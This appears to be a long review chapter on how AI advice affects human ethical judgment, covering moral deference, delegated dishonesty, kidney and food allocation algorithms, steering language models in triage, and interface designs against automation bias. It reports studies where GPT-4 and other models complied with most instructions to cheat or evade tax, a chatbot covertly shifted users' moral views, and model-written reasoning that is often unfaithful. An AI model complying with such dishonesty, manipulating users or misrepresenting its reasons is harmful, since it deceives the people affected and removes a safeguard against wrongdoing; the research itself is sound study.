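*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an experiment from May 2023 with 1,269 people. Participants considered a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge and into its path. Before judging whether this would be right, each read advice either for or against pushing the stranger, which ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The researchers also varied whether the advice included an argument and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows the share of participants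 who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Opposite advice produced a difference of at least 43 percentage points in every row. Neither including an argument nor changing the source of the advice made a significant difference. People accepted opposite answers to the same question, even when they saw no reasons for either. This is a problem even though there is nothing wrong with changing one's mind after good advice, and people ask each other for moral advice too.

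Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are distressing and that taking advice is an easy way to avoid that distress. If so, people may be most likely to defer in the hard cases where organisations want human judgment. The experiment can't confirm this, because it used only one dilemma and participants' answers had no real consequences. The researchers note that ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. An official who has thought about a type of case for years may also be harder to sway than someone who meets an unfamiliar dilemma in an online survey.

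More recent experiments let people interact with a model. In one experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 274 participants each used a model with duty-based principles, a model with utilitarian principles (judging actions by their overall benefits and harms) or a control. Compared with the control group, people who used the duty-based model became more inclined to judge by duties (by 0.77 standard deviations) and less utilitarian (by 0.75). People who used the utilitarian model became more utilitarian (by 0.67), but their inclination to judge by duties did not fall significantly.

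A chatbot's influence on people's moral judgments may last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their judgments and others with a control chatbot. The first chatbot made people's judgments stricter or more lenient, as the researchers intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The control chatbot had no effect. Participants didn't realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found the two equally likeable and convincing. Their views on punishment did not change. The study was small and needs repeating, especially because it is surprising that a brief conversation's effect would grow over time.

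If these effects carry over to work, whoever writes a model's instructions could influence the ethical judgment of everyone who consults it. Officers who take advice from the same model may all err in the same direction, whereas mistakes they made on their own would sometimes go in opposite directions.

The advice can also depend on how someone tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Changing the point of view had a large effect on the models' verdicts, while superficial changes to the text had relatively little. An officer who asks a model whether it is fair to stop a payment will probably describe the case from the agency's point of view. The claimant might describe the same events differently and get a different answer.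 If the officer treats the model's agreement as an independent second opinion, a one-sided view may seem better supported than it is.

### Using a machine to keep one's distance from a wrong

People who defer to a machine may not notice that they have stopped judging for themselves. Others know an act is wrong but find it easier to have a machine do it. People avoid profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tests whether delegating to a machine weakens this restraint.

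They used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw the result of a die roll in private and reported it, earning one US cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

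- Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.
- Of those who wrote rules for which number the machine should report after each roll, about 75% were honest.
- Of those who chose training data, about 50% were honest. They could pick examples with honest reports, some cheating, or a 6 every time.
- Of those who set a goal on a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% were honest.

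People cheated more when they could be vague. By turning a dial towards profit, they could leave the details to the machine and avoid thinking of the result as their own lie, without having to spell out a rule such as reporting a 6 after rolling a 1. This doesn't explain why honesty fell to 75% even when people had to write explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected. Choosing a dial setting is also not quite the same as reporting a false number, but the main results held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead. They also held in a second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate.

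Organisations often instruct machines through training data and goals. An agency can train a model on past refusals, or set it to reduce losses, without writing down that it should refuse some honest claimants, though managers may know that it will. Köbis and colleagues give a real example from ride-hailing, where profit-maximising algorithms prompted drivers to relocate in order to create artificial surge pricing.

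In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They asked people and machines to cheat about equally often. Other participants and the language model GPT-4 then received the instructions, and both nearly always followed the honest ones. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 complied with 93% of instructions to cheat fully, while people complied with 42%, even though they could earn a bonus by complying.

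There was a similar difference in a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. GPT-4 complied with 61% of instructions to evade the tax completely, while human agents complied with 26%. In this game, people also asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 83% of their income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

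A manager who wants to do something wrong through human staff has to find people willing to do it. An organisation that replaces staff with a machine may therefore lose a safeguard it never deliberately created. In the die-roll task, people failed to carry out 58% of the instructions to cheat fully, compared with only 7% for GPT-4.

Köbis and colleagues then tested whether warnings would make models less likely to cheat. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of instructions to cheat fully in the die-roll task, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. The warnings were a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. The researchers put each one either in the system instructions, which set a model's general behaviour, or at the end of the user's instructions.

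Warnings generally reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The outright ban worked best at the end of the user's instructions. To use it, organisations would have to anticipate each kind of wrongdoing and add a specific ban to every relevant request. A general rule would be much easier to apply, but it was less effective. For GPT-4, any of the six combinations was enough to make refusal the most common response, while the newer models were harder to dissuade. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures don't show how often the models of late 2026 would comply. The first two studies didn't involve language models, so their results about what people ask for don't depend on how well newer models refuse.

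The sums of money were small, but the die-roll task predicts some real behaviour, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. Delegation at work differs from the experiments in ways that could make people more honest. For example, a written instruction to a machine may leave more evidence than a spoken request to a colleague. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, so giving people that choice could prevent some of the cheating.

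### When people do correct the machine

The human agents who refused to cheat used their ethical judgment even though it cost them money. People can also correct a machine's factual mistakes, as they did in the bird-classification and LungDiag experiments. In the résumé experiment, some participants resisted a bias that matched familiar stereotypes.

In these cases, people could see for themselves that the machine or the instruction was wrong, because they knew the subject, recognised the prejudice or read an explicit request to cheat. It is harder to notice that a machine's grade for an applicant is slightly too low because she is Italian, so a person who would refuse to discriminate on request may still pass on the machine's discrimination.

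Laboratory tasks may underestimate how many mistakes reviewers can correct when they are able to look for missing facts, because participants see only the information researchers give them. They can't phone an applicant, ask a colleague or discover that a claimant has fled from home. The Commission's interviewees said they wanted more context, such as a résumé.

Experiments may also overstate how well reviewers perform at work. Participants make only a few decisions, usually without a backlog or a manager who wants quick results, so complacency has little time to develop. Ethical judgment is also hard to measure when people disagree about the right answer. Researchers can count false die-roll reports or compare how often people choose men and women. But if advice changes someone's view on whether a frail patient should undergo a painful treatment, researchers can measure the change but may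 not be able to tell whether the person's judgment got worse.

### Does moral skill fade?

Bainbridge also warned that operators who only monitor a machine lose the skills they need to take over from it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people develop practical knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Some philosophers worry about "moral deskilling", in which people get worse at ethical judgment because they practise it less when machines are involved. For example, a benefits officer who no longer decides difficult cases may get worse at noticing when a rule treats someone unfairly.

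This may not happen. People also make ethical judgments at home and among colleagues, so a single task at work isn't their only practice. A machine that handles routine claims could give an officer more time for difficult ones. A chatbot that raises objections could help people practise moral reasoning, although the trolley experiment suggests that many would just accept its answer.

The experiments provide little direct evidence on whether working with machines makes people worse at ethical judgment. Over twelve decisions in the Commission's study, professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it. But this doesn't show that they kept their skills, because preferences are not skills, and some of these preferences were prejudices. The chatbot study found changes in moral views after two weeks, but people can change their views without becoming worse at moral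 reasoning. To test for deskilling, researchers could follow similar employees who work with and without a machine for several years, then compare how well the two groups handle difficult cases on their own.

Such a study would also need to consider whether employees learn from their decisions when no machine is involved. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted feedback on how their own decisions and the AI's turned out. An officer who never hears what happened to the families they refused may learn little from making those decisions.

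## Can a machine be made to apply human ethical priorities?

A machine can apply priorities that people have set in advance, and in narrow tasks its choices match theirs about four times in five. It is less clear whether the machine captures the reasons behind people's choices or can handle a case its designers did not foresee.

Organisations collect these priorities through preference elicitation, usually by asking people to choose between imaginary cases. Because people give their judgments before seeing a machine's recommendation, they can't defer to it, as they might when reviewing cases one by one. Preference elicitation also suits decisions that people can't make individually. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give three reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. There may be no time to ask anyone,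 as when a car is about to crash. Each decision may be too small to bother a person with, like the choice of an online advertisement. Or the moral choice may be part of a calculation too large for people to do.

Programmers could instead write a moral theory into the machine. But philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and a rule like "minimise harm" is too vague to settle real cases. Freedman and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which people name the facts that should count and a program learns from their choices how much weight to give each one.

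### From choices to weights

Suppose a hospital wants a machine to help decide who gets a donated kidney. The usual method has five steps:

1. Choose the features. The designers ask people which facts about a patient should matter, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the years the patient has waited.
2. Show paired cases. Each participant sees two imaginary patients at a time and picks one to receive the kidney.
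3. Fit the weights. A program finds the weight for each feature that makes the participant's choices as probable as possible.
4. Combine several people's weights, for example by averaging them or by letting each person's model vote.
5. Apply the result to real patients.

A common model for the third step is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · (*x*A − *x*B))).

Here *x*A and *x*B are the two patients' features and *w* is the list of weights. The dot means the program multiplies each difference between the patients by its weight and adds up the results. The probability is 50% if the patients' scores are equal, and it moves towards 0% or 100% as the gap between the scores grows. The model uses probabilities because people don't always answer the same question in the same way.

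In an invented example, a model scores two patients who need the same kidney, adding 0.10 for each year of life gained and 0.30 for each year waited. A year of waiting therefore counts as much as three extra years of life. Patient A would gain 15 years and has waited 1, for a score of 1.8. Patient B would gain 8 years and has waited 4, for a score of 2.0. A's score is 0.2 lower, so the model picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.2)), or 0.45. A machine that always chose the higher score would give the kidney to B.

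Now suppose the machine is meant to stand in for a doctor who gives priority to anyone who would gain at least ten years. This doctor always picks A, so the fitted model does not capture the doctor's reasoning.

Changing the weights would not fix this. Suppose the doctor chooses whoever has waited longer when both patients would gain at least ten years of life. The doctor picks a patient who would gain 10 years and has waited 1 year over a patient who would gain 9 and has waited 4, so one extra year of life must outweigh three years of waiting. But the doctor also picks a patient who would gain 11 years and has waited 4 over a patient who would gain 20 and has waited 1, so three years of waiting must outweigh nine extra years of life. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so the program will get some of the doctor's choices wrong whatever weights it uses.

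A designer who knows about the rule can easily fix the model. Adding "gains at least ten years" as a third feature with a weight of 5 makes the model pick A with probability 0.99. But the program can't give weight to a feature that nobody has included, so someone has to ask the doctor how they decide.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues tried the method on kidney exchange. Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible. Two such pairs can swap, so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Algorithms already search for the best set of swaps in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. Often several sets would help the same number of patients. Committees usually set the weights for choosing between them, in ways that outsiders find hard to follow.

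The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should and should not count. Eighty named age, although the instructions had used age as an example. Fifty-three named health-related behaviour such as drinking, and 44 named general health. Only 18 named having dependants.

Another 289 people compared imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. These features give eight types of patient and 28 pairs, and every participant judged all 28. They chose the 30-year-old light drinker without cancer in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6% of theirs. They held heavy drinking against a patient more than cancer.

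The program turned these choices into a score for each type of patient. The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that reached this number. The researchers restricted the scores in this way because they had never asked whether two young patients should come before three old ones.

In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the priority scores. But with the scores, the most favoured type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change was among pairs that were hard to match because of their blood types.

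Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. This suggests that small errors in the weights matter little when the weights are used only to break ties. If an algorithm could give up one transplant to make another possible, the size of each weight would matter a great deal.

The scores also hide disagreement, because an algorithm with one fixed set always puts the same type of patient first, even if a large minority would have chosen differently. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, estimated how weights vary across the population. Each time a new pair joined the exchange, the algorithm drew a new set of weights from this range to rank possible recipients of that donor's kidney, so minority views decided some cases. In simulations, this method chose recipients who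 ranked higher by the varied weights than those chosen with a single set of scores, and it matched no fewer patients. However, the comparison favours the new method because it measures each donation by the same weights that the algorithm used to choose it. Random weights also mean that two similar patients may get different results by luck, which some people would consider fair and others arbitrary.

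Neither version was ready for hospitals. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores directly. They say a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, and that whoever sets the priorities should get expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### Sharing out donated food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with people who had a direct stake in the decisions of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and schools to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day, and often chose whichever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier places could mean longer drives for volunteers, so someone had to decide how to balance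 need and distance.

Over a year, the researchers built a model for each of 23 participants, who were staff, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organisations. Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, and chose one from each pair. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each feature. Most participants then wrote their own scoring rules, and many compared more pairs after thinking about those rules.

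The researchers tested both kinds of model on 50 new pairs. Across the 14 people with results for both, the fitted weights predicted 83% of choices on average and the self-written rules predicted 78%. Accuracy varied widely between people. The fitted weights predicted 94% of one person's choices but only 56% of another's, for whom the self-written rules predicted 80%.

Participants then chose which model should represent them: ten chose the fitted weights and five chose their own rules. One of the five preferred his rules even though they predicted only 76% of his choices, compared with 90% for the fitted weights. He thought that policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

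Lee and colleagues combined the models using the Borda rule. Each model ranks every potential recipient of a donation. If there are 300, its first choice gets 299 points, its second 298 and its last none. The recipient with the most points across all the models comes first. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The study included only three staff members, so each had about five times as many votes as a person from a recipient organisation.

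The researchers tested the combined model on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality between recipient organisations with the Gini index, which is 0 if all get the same number of donations and 100 if one gets everything. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' choices and 42 for the model's. The model also sent more food to poorer areas, and the median delivery distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. In this case, the feared conflict between need and distance came largely from habit, because dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently. The test used old records, though, so it couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

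Building the models also showed the staff that some of them favoured large organisations and others medium-sized ones, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than the staff had assumed.

### Steering a language model with instructions

Fitting weights requires many answers from each person. With a language model, a designer can describe a priority in words instead. Researchers have tested this on medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there isn't enough care for everyone.

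In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues tested language models on 62 triage scenarios about six attributes of a decision-maker: fairness, risk aversion, utilitarianism, sticking to protocol, continuing to treat current patients, and "moral desert", the view that people who behave well deserve better treatment. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each possible answer as high or low on an attribute. The researchers defined the attribute for the model and instructed it to act as someone high or low on it. The model's score was the share of scenarios in which it chose an answer with the matching label.

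To get steadier answers, Hu and colleagues ran each scenario five times with the instruction they wanted and five times with its opposite. They counted each answer under the first instruction as a vote for the choice it picked, and each answer under the opposite instruction as a vote against the choice it picked.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes one case in which a car has hit a thief and a person trying to stop the thief. The thief has worse injuries. Without steering, a language model chose to treat the thief first. When instructed to value moral desert highly, it chose the other person, citing their greater "moral merit".

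*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added more structure. The language model lists the relevant facts, scores how much each one matters to each option under the chosen priority, and drops those that hardly matter. The system then adds up the scores and picks the option with the highest total. If the priority is fairness, for example, the system should drop a patient's social status and keep the severity of the injury. The table shows how often different systems chose the answer that fitted the instruction.

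| Test | System | High targets | Low targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 62 scenarios | Llama 2 13B, not steered | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 62 scenarios | Llama 2 13B, steered, with votes | 83.0% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, same scenarios | Four models, steered by instruction only | | | 65.7–75.3% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, same scenarios | Kaleido-XXL, a model built to relate actions to values | | | 82.6% |
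| Chen and colleagues, 200 scenarios | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 88.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, 200 scenarios | GPT-4o with DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% | 79.3% |

A model that ignores the instruction scores about 50%, because it gives the same answer for the high and low targets and only one of them is right. GPT-4o with a plain prompt came close to this, usually choosing the "high" answer even when the instruction called for the "low" one. Steering also doesn't work equally well for every model. Falcon 7B, which Hu and colleagues also tested, stayed below 50% even with their full method.

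Some of the detailed results rest on very few cases. For example, Kaleido-XXL's 100% score on sticking to protocol comes from three scenarios, and its 50% score on fairness comes from six. The language models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may follow such instructions better.

These scores measure only whether a model follows the instruction, so better steering would not make its decisions more ethical. In these tests, low fairness can mean favouring friends or people of high status, and a model told to do this gets full marks for doing it. The scenarios also made it obvious which answer fitted which attribute, and most tested one attribute at a time. A medic has to weigh several attributes at once, without being told which choice reflects which.

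### People who use rules instead of weights

The doctor with the ten-year rule is invented, but real people reason in similar ways. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their choices between pairs of patients. Ten used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that simple weights can't express. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many, and one explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Others counted waiting time only from about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

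Participants also ignored differences they considered small, or let one feature change the importance of another. Two of them considered dependants only if the dependants were likely to be young. A few did add up points for each patient, much as the standard model assumes.

Simple weights can still predict choices well. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks and decision trees on the food data, but simple weights gave the most accurate predictions, possibly because a few dozen answers per person are too few to train a more complicated model. But good predictions on familiar cases don't show that the model has found the person's reasons. If the hospital starts to see many patients who would gain nine or ten years, the doctor's rule and the fitted weights will disagree more often.

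Freedman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving each type of patient its own score instead of adding up points for age, drinking and cancer. But this works only for a handful of features, because three yes-or-no features give 28 pairs of patient types to compare, whereas ten give more than half a million. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a machine apply a person's rules first and use weights only when the rules don't settle the case. They would also interview people about their reasons, which costs more than a survey but can reveal a threshold that the designers hadn't thought of.

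### Priorities that change

Elicitation also depends on people having stable priorities. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about what mattered while explaining it. One said that a patient's working hours should not count, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decisions. In an earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, many people gave different answers when they saw the same kidney dilemma at different times.

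Some changes in people's answers reflect learning, and a good method can make use of them. One volunteer in the food project sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When he had to write down a rule, he decided that size should not matter, then compared new pairs of organisations to check whether he could stick to it. A benefits agency could let its officers revise their answers before it fits a model to them, and repeat the exercise every few years.

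The way people are asked for their priorities can change the priorities they give. A staff member at 412 Food Rescue gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, and more to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily work. She chose the model based on her comparisons, though she also found the one based on her rules appealing. Someone could reasonably argue that only the rules expressed her ethics, because her workload shaped the comparisons.

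Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar conflict in hiring. A manager says that educational diversity matters, but consistently picks graduates of elite universities. A machine that learns from the manager's choices will copy that preference. The researchers suggest showing managers the conflict and asking them whether to change the model or the decisions. This puts the priorities people endorse above their habits, which makes sense if the aim is ethical judgment rather than imitation.

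### Explanations that may not be the real reasons

When a machine decides by adding up weighted features, its arithmetic can be used to explain the decision. In the kidney example, patient A can be told that B's three extra years of waiting counted for more than A's seven extra years of life. That explanation is true of the machine's decision, even though the doctor would never have reasoned that way.

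Language models have the opposite problem. They can explain a choice in terms that sound like a doctor's, but the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the choice. According to the 2026 paper by Keswani and colleagues, researchers have found that the reasoning language models write out is often unfaithful in this sense. Giving a model written principles doesn't solve this, because nobody can reliably check whether a principle it cites caused the decision. Chen and colleagues' system links its explanation to explicit scores, which helps, but a language model also produces those scores.

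People need to know the actual reason for a decision to contest it effectively. If a hospital tells patients that they were denied a kidney because their expected benefit was low, they will gather medical evidence that they would benefit. That evidence will not help their appeal if the model was responding to something else in their file.

Keswani and colleagues argue that machines which make high-stakes decisions on a person's behalf should reason as that person would with enough time and information, and they cite a survey in which many people wanted this. Others argue that a machine's inner workings are irrelevant if it makes the same choices as a careful doctor, and Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria and is enough for many uses. A stronger reason to consider how a machine reasons is that matching choices on past cases is weak evidence of how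 it will choose in new ones. Two methods can give the same answer in every test case and then give different answers for a patient unlike any in the test.

### Whose priorities count?

Someone still has to decide whom to ask, which features to offer and how to combine the answers. In the kidney study, the people who ranked 30-year-olds above 70-year-olds were 37 on average, and none was older than 70. In the food project, the people who would eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues left them out partly because those people knew little about how the deliveries worked and the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

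In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) make a deeper objection based on systems that assign pupils to schools. They argue that ranking a fixed set of options is an insufficient and unequal way to give people a voice. A family can rank the nearby schools but can't use the ranking to say that all of them are bad. Similarly, people choosing between two kidney patients can't say that the hospital should recruit more donors.

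Widely shared priorities may also be unjust, and *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) raises the concern that learning them could perpetuate injustice. Designers can leave out features such as race, as Freedman and colleagues did, but the remaining features may carry some of the same bias. In the Commission's hiring experiment, professionals who chose without AI favoured some groups, and a machine trained on their choices would apply that bias to every applicant.

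The argument for elicitation is that someone's priorities decide these cases anyway. A committee's weights or a dispatcher's habits are also value judgments, and outsiders find them harder to see or object to. Once priorities are written down as weights, anyone with access can test what happens if waiting time counts for twice as much. This is an advantage only if the organisation publishes the weights and lets people challenge them.

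Elicitation works best when values conflict in a predictable way, such as need against distance. It does little to help a machine detect that a rule fits a case badly, because a model can't respond to a fact that none of its features captures, however carefully people chose its weights. For this reason, most participants in the food project wanted a person to make the final decision. Lee and colleagues' system shows the dispatcher twelve recommended recipients, with the reasons for each and how every group ranked it. The dispatcher can choose a place that the model ranked lower if, for example, its cooks make good use of peaches.

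## Which interface designs help people judge for themselves?

No interface design reliably gets people to judge for themselves. Asking for a person's own view before showing the machine's answer has helped in some experiments and failed in others. Explanations can make people more sceptical or more trusting without improving their decisions. Showing people a rating of how reliable the machine is on each case looks more promising, but most of the evidence comes from one small trial. Nearly all the experiments use tasks with a right answer, so they test whether people catch errors, which is only part of ethical judgment.

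### Asking for the person's view first

When people see a recommendation first, they tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, while the most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time.

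Cognitive forcing means designing an interface to interrupt people's automatic acceptance of a machine's answer. The simplest version makes people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's.

Public agencies usually show officials the machine's assessment before they have recorded their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never have to state their own view. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time.

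Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see an AI's rating. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, most of them clearly. A simulated AI rated the chance of guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. About half the participants saw its rating before giving their own judgment, and the rest saw it afterwards. In this experiment and a second one, the wrong rating harmed people's judgments more when they saw it first.

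Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion followed fewer of its wrong suggestions, though they still followed some. In the other, Green and Chen asked people to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. The most accurate estimates came from people who made their own estimate first, then revised it after seeing the algorithm's.

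The obvious cost is time, because people have to decide every case twice.

### A trial with a failing AI

Cognitive forcing failed in a harder test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on November 13, 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations to get worse with each block of ten sounds. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and the on-screen picture of each sound came from a different recording, as an extra clue to the malfunction.

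Half the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they classified each sound. The other half first classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians alone |
| 3 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians alone |
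| 4 | 0% | 58%, also worse than physicians alone |

The figures for physicians alone come from the first answers of the group that judged before seeing the AI. Those answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so the physicians did worse because of the AI's advice, not because the sounds had become harder.

In the last block, physicians who saw the AI's output first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who judged first. The researchers had expected the opposite. With 24 physicians in each group, a gap of about one sound in ten is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it doesn't protect people from a failing machine.

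Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the drop in reliability.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the initial answers fell sooner than trust in the AI did, even though those answers were as good as before. The AI's advertised accuracy may explain this. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the physician should expect only the AI to be right in 24% of cases (0.96 × 0.25) and only the physician to be right in 3% (0.04 × 0.75). The AI would then be right in 24 of every 27 disagreements, or 89%, so giving way is reasonable. But if the AI is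 really right only half the time, the physician is right in 75% of disagreements and should stand firm.

Committing to a view first does not correct a false belief about the machine, but the number of disagreements might. In ten sounds, this physician can be expected to disagree about three times with an AI that is 96% accurate, and seven or eight times with one that is always wrong. An interface that collects people's first answers could count the disagreements and flag a sudden rise. Without such a count, physicians may take each disagreement as a sign of their own weakness.

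This may also be why judging first helped in the mock trials. The witness statements clearly pointed to one verdict, and nobody had told the participants that the AI was 96% accurate. A physician listening to a faint heart murmur has much weaker evidence to rely on.

The trial has limits. The AI declined quickly and always in the same order, whereas a real system might fail in subtler ways. The physicians also had no patient to examine. Schlicker and colleagues think that fatigue and time pressure would make oversight even harder in a hospital. They also think judging first may have the benefit of keeping diagnostic skills in use, though the trial didn't measure this.

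### Explaining the advice

Explanations are supposed to help people spot bad advice by showing how the machine arrived at it. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) tested this in an online experiment with 1,565 people. In each of 16 rounds, participants guessed how many dots an image contained, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up. Most of the images had denser dots in the middle, so its estimates for them were far too low.

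Some participants saw the three areas marked on the image, with a short description of the method. They followed the advice less than people who got no explanation, but their guesses were no more accurate and may have been worse. They seem to have detected the bias without knowing how to correct it. Similarly, a benefits officer who learns that a fraud score relies too heavily on changes of address could have a reason to distrust the score but no way to tell what it should have been.

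Other participants saw the correct number after each round. They also followed the advice less, and their guesses improved, perhaps partly because the last correct answer was a good starting point for the next guess. People who got both the explanation and the correct answers did no better than people who got neither, so adding more help can cancel the benefit of help that works on its own.

The experiment did find some calibrated trust. One group, which got both kinds of help, saw images with evenly spread dots in every second round. The even spread made the algorithm accurate, and the group followed its advice more closely in those rounds.

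Explanations may work better when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with a total of 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For example, an officer can easily check "This claimant gave two different addresses" in the file, but can only choose whether to believe "This claim resembles past frauds". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

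A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations led users to overestimate how accurate language models' answers were, according to *Who Does What?*, a 2026 study of the roles people give these models.

### Confidence ratings and warnings

A confidence rating for each case can help people decide which outputs to check, which an overall accuracy figure can't do because it is the same for every case.

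*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rating with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, and the group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

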